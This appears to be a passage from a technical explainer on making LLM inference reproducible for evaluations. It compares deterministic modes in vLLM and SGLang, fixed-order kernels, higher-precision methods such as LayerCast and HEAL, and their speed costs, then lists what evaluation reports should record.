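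Thinking Machines timed 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the standard version.

These kernels don't make different GPU models give the same results. They hold constant what software controls, but an A100's tensor cores still add eight products at a time and an H100's add 16. Thinking Machines notes that a different software version may also change the result.

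### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both of these inference engines now have a mode based on batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's version and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always gave one. At that time, the deterministic mode worked only on one or two GPUs. Two GPUs are a special case because they produce only two partial sums, and swapping two numbers doesn't change their total.

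Support for deterministic inference has since widened. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta. An earlier version of that page listed an H100 or newer as a requirement, but the mode now also runs on A100s and on some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have tested it on models ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V3.

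Measured slowdowns vary widely. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when all requests were submitted at once. The slowdown was larger on a server with mixed traffic, which generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because all of them then had to use the slower kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's mode more than doubled response times. For models spread over several GPUs, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two engines' repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as their normal modes.

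The guarantee may also be incomplete. In Kadadekar's rerun of refusal tests, vLLM's mode eliminated all 22 label flips. But *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched logits in both engines' modes after varying the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused stored results (prefix caching). An evaluator who relies on one of these modes should therefore run some prompts under different loads and compare the logits. Switching off prefix caching is probably safest.

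### Cheaper ways to fix the order

Most ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order when batches have the same shape. Keeping the shape fixed is therefore often enough to make results repeatable, and the server can keep using its fast kernels. *BlockLock* does this and increases response time by 5.4% to 6.9% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with four requests per batch. *CoRun* (2026) uses a similar method and pads incomplete batches. Fixed shapes suit an evaluator with a private server and a fixed list of prompts. A public service with uneven traffic would probably waste more computation on padding.

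Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the engine switches between kernels. Their system fixes the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs. It increased the time per token by only 4% to 17% on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. If these results hold on other models, the large slowdowns of existing modes may soon be avoidable.

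LLM-42, the system built by Gond and colleagues, lets the server make rounding differences and repairs the ones that change a token:

1. The server generates a short run of tokens with its ordinary kernels.
2. It processes those tokens again in a pass that always has the same shape, which gives a repeatable choice at each position.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, substitutes the repeatable token there, and discards the rest.
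4. It replaces the cached results with those from the repeatable pass and continues.

The last step matters even if every token matched, because small differences in the cache could change a later token.

Checking tokens in long runs takes less computation, but a mismatch then wastes more work. In one test, the server regenerated 7% of tokens with runs of 32 tokens and 46% with runs of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short runs from several requests together. In the example with 11 requests, their server generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's mode.

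This advantage depends on most requests not needing a repeatable answer. When every request needed one, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's mode on seven of eight workloads, but 6% slower on the other. LLM-42 would be most useful to a company that wants to serve evaluators and ordinary users from the same machines. Like batch-invariant kernels, it doesn't make results match across different GPU models.

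### Making the rounding error smaller

Running a model entirely in FP32 makes most rounding differences too small to matter, but the weights need twice as much memory as in BF16. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights of the linear layers (the model's main matrix multiplications) in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before use, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged between configurations, compared with over 90% in BF16.

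The main drawback is that the model runs more slowly. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with LayerCast and found that it took 13.1 times as long per token as BF16 on an H100, 12.3 times as long on an A100 and 4.4 times as long on AMD's MI300X. Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 roughly doubles the time, and Du and colleagues measured an increase of only 38% for a small model handling one request at a time. The number of requests handled at once probably explains much of this range. A GPU handling few requests spends most of its time reading weights from memory, but arithmetic matters more as the number grows, and an H100 does BF16 arithmetic almost 15 times as fast as FP32. Evaluators who run large batches should therefore expect a slowdown nearer the top of the range.

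Zhu and colleagues designed HEAL to get similar precision from the fast 16-bit hardware. It represents each number $x$ that enters a matrix multiplication as a pair of FP16 numbers:

$$x \approx x_{\text{hi}} + \frac{x_{\text{lo}}}{2^{10}}$$

If $x = 1.0043$, the nearest FP16 number is 1.00390625, which leaves a remainder of about 0.00039. HEAL multiplies the remainder by 1,024 and stores the result, about 0.403, as the second number. The GPU multiplies each number by the weights and adds the two results.

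Attention requires a different approach, because storing two numbers for every cached value would double the size of the cache. HEAL stores the cached values as 16-bit integers with a shared scale. The integers have no exponent bits, so they are usually more precise than FP16 in the same space. The kernel splits them into FP16 pairs only when needed.

With HEAL, 0.06% to 0.10% of answers differed from the FP32 reference, compared with 8% to 17% in BF16. On Qwen3-14B, HEAL took 2.1 to 2.2 times as long per token as BF16. A simpler version keeps the hidden state in FP32 between layers and does the matrix multiplications in ordinary FP16. It added only 8% to 14% to the time and cut the share of changed answers for Qwen3-14B from 8.0% to 1.4%, so it may be the better choice for routine testing.

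Du and colleagues recompute the final layer in FP32 when a decision is close. This increased response time by only 1.4%, the smallest increase among the methods here. The share of texts that matched between BF16 and FP16 rose by 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the method helps little with batches of 8 or when FP8 is used throughout.

Using more FP32 arithmetic can make results less repeatable. When Du and colleagues recomputed the final layer in FP32 at every step, TinyLlama's texts matched on 60 of 100 problems, slightly fewer than the 63 they got by recomputing only the close decisions. Recomputing every step also took about two and a half times as long. Extending the recomputation to earlier layers reduced the matches to 44. They attribute this to changing the logits at steps where the decision was not close, which creates new places for the texts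 to diverge. Rounding the logits to a coarser grid before choosing a token had no effect.

### Why a smaller error is not a guarantee

Higher precision makes token flips rarer but never rules them out. Cooper and colleagues measured the margin between the top two tokens at 2.6 million token choices. About 1% of margins were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. Near zero, the share of margins below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so an error one-tenth as large causes about one-tenth as many flips.

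Changing the GPU typically moved the margin by 0.06 in BF16 and by 0.00002 to 0.00004 with LayerCast. The LayerCast figure implies very roughly one flip per million tokens, or about one in a test with 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each. The measured results are similar. Across an A100, an L40S and an H100, LayerCast gave different texts on at most 0.51% of problems, and on none in seven of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while BF16 gave different texts on 31% to 100% of problems.

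This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that small errors rarely change an answer, because most questions in their test have no decision close enough for such an error to matter. But the answer to a particular prompt could still change, even if the average rate is low.

### The same bits on different machines

Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, adds numbers in the linear layers in the same order on every GPU. The shape of the multiplication alone determines where the kernel splits a sum, and the kernel always adds the pieces in the same order. It reads weights in BF16, converts them to FP32 internally, and does the arithmetic on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which, unlike its tensor cores, follow the IEEE 754 standard. Because ReproFuse never writes an FP32 copy of the weights to memory, it runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

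All seven multiplications that Cooper and colleagues tested gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. In full runs of three models on four benchmarks, only one problem produced different texts, and its final answer was the same. The difference came from an attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The logits matched exactly at 98% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only about 10% when one GPU was the H100. A complete guarantee would therefore need fixed-order attention too. Agreement between GPUs from different manufacturers remains untested.

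Donaghy and colleagues fixed every operation in the training of Open-1B, so their guarantee covers the whole model and extends to ordinary processors and Apple GPUs. An auditor can repeat a single training step on a consumer GPU and check it against the published record. However, training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as with standard PyTorch, and a BF16 version took 12.2 times as long on one eight-GPU machine. These figures are only a rough guide to how much an evaluation would slow down, because an evaluation needs just the forward pass.

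Numerical analysts have also found ways to make a sum come out the same in any order. ReproBLAS, a library from James Demmel and colleagues, cuts each number at fixed positions, as a bookkeeper might put pounds and pence in separate columns, and adds each column on its own. Every entry in a column is a multiple of the same unit, so the computer can add the entries exactly, like integers, and round only when it combines the columns. The result would then not depend on how many cores or GPUs shared the sum. Zhu and colleagues warn that such methods often slow a model down substantially and still need every other operation to be repeatable.

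A more limited solution exists for evaluators who change only the number of GPUs. *CoRun* describes kernels that add numbers in one fixed tree, within each GPU and between GPUs. The tree stays the same when the operator splits a layer across four GPUs instead of two.

The table compares the methods. Their developers used different models, hardware and workloads, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

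| Method | Guarantee | Scope | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant modes | Same bits in principle, with some mismatches found | Any batch, on one GPU model and software version | From 24% fewer tokens per second to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Fixed batch shape (*BlockLock*) | Same bits | One GPU model, fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% more time |
| Fixed kernel selection (Xin and colleagues) | Same bits | Any batch, on one deployment | 4–17% more time per token |
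| LLM-42 | Same tokens | Any batch, on one GPU model | About 2% fewer tokens per second with one repeatable request in 11, more if all need it |
| FP32 final layer | None, but more texts match | BF16 and FP16, batch sizes below 8 | Under 4% more time |
| HEAL | None, but 0.06–0.10% of answers change | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 2.1–2.2 times the time per token |
| LayerCast | None, but at most 0.51% of texts change between GPU types | Three NVIDIA GPU models | 4.4–13.1 times the time per token |
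| ReproFuse | Same bits in linear layers | Three NVIDIA GPU models | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| Open-1B's operations | Same bits | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times the training time |
| Reproducible summation | Same sum in any order | One operation at a time | Often substantial |

### Exact replay or repeated runs

Exact replay is the right choice when any mismatch would be informative. An auditor can use it to check that a developer's published response came from the stated model. An engineer who changes a safety filter can use it to make sure that a changed label was caused by the filter and not the batch size.

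Repeated runs are better for estimating how often a model fails. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling randomly over several runs and reporting the average score, average response length and error bars. They suggest FP32 for evaluators who can do only one greedy run.

On an H100, one response computed in FP32 with LayerCast can take as long as 13 ordinary BF16 responses, so evaluators may have to choose between one FP32 run and many BF16 runs. Suppose a model fails on 5% of 1,000 prompts. Sampling each prompt 13 times would reduce the random variation in its score from 0.69 percentage points to about 0.19, and show which prompts the model fails only occasionally. A single FP32 run gives a more repeatable score, but only one response to each prompt.

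The single response from a repeatable test may also be unrepresentative of what users get. In the Feynman test, the model gave two versions of his birthplace with ordinary kernels but only one with batch-invariant kernels. If a model complied with a harmful request in eight of 1,000 ordinary runs, a perfectly repeatable test could miss that behavior every time. Testing a model in FP32 has the same weakness if users will run it in BF16 or 4 bits, and 4-bit weights can also change the refusal rate.

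Evaluators can combine the two approaches by sampling many responses and making each one replayable. SGLang does this by computing random noise from a seed, adding it to the logits and choosing the token with the highest total, so the same seed and logits always give the same token. But two totals can be nearly tied, just as two logits can, so a different GPU may still change the choice. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses seed 42 unless the user sets another, so an evaluator who wants ten different samples has to supply ten seeds.

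Error bars from one configuration don't show how much the score would change on another. An evaluator who wants to claim that a result holds across GPU types or batch sizes should repeat at least part of the test on a few configurations, including the one closest to the deployment setup, and report how many labels changed in each direction.

### What an evaluation report should record

A second laboratory can't tell whether a mismatch is surprising without knowing what the first one ran. A useful record would include:

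| Part of the evaluation | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Hardware | GPU model, number of GPUs and how they share the model |
| Batching | Maximum batch size, and whether other users' requests shared the server |
| Software | Versions of the inference engine, PyTorch and CUDA, the attention kernel, and whether prefix caching and a deterministic mode were on |
| Formats | Weights, arithmetic and cached results, including whether TF32 was allowed |
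| Prompts and decoding | The exact tokens sent to the model, temperature, seeds, penalties and token limit |
| Grader | Model or program version, instructions, temperature and seeds, plus the details above if the evaluator hosts it |
| Results | The response and label for every item in every run |

Evaluators can describe most of their setup in a few lines. Cooper and colleagues, for example, state that they used one GPU per run, a batch size of 32, PyTorch 2.6.0, CUDA 12.4, Triton 3.2.0 and vLLM 0.8 with a named attention kernel. They also report running each test with three seeds and fixing the date in Llama's prompt. An evaluator who tests a model through a company's public service can't see most of these details. The best substitute is to record the model's full name and the time of each request, and to repeat some of the prompts on another day.

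Pape and colleagues found that many conference papers don't name the inference engine, but their survey doesn't show how often developers' system cards or evaluation institutes' reports include such details. Publishing the evaluation code lets others check settings that nobody thought to write down. Japan AISI had released its evaluation program as open-source software, which allowed Tamba to discover that the program never set the grader's temperature.
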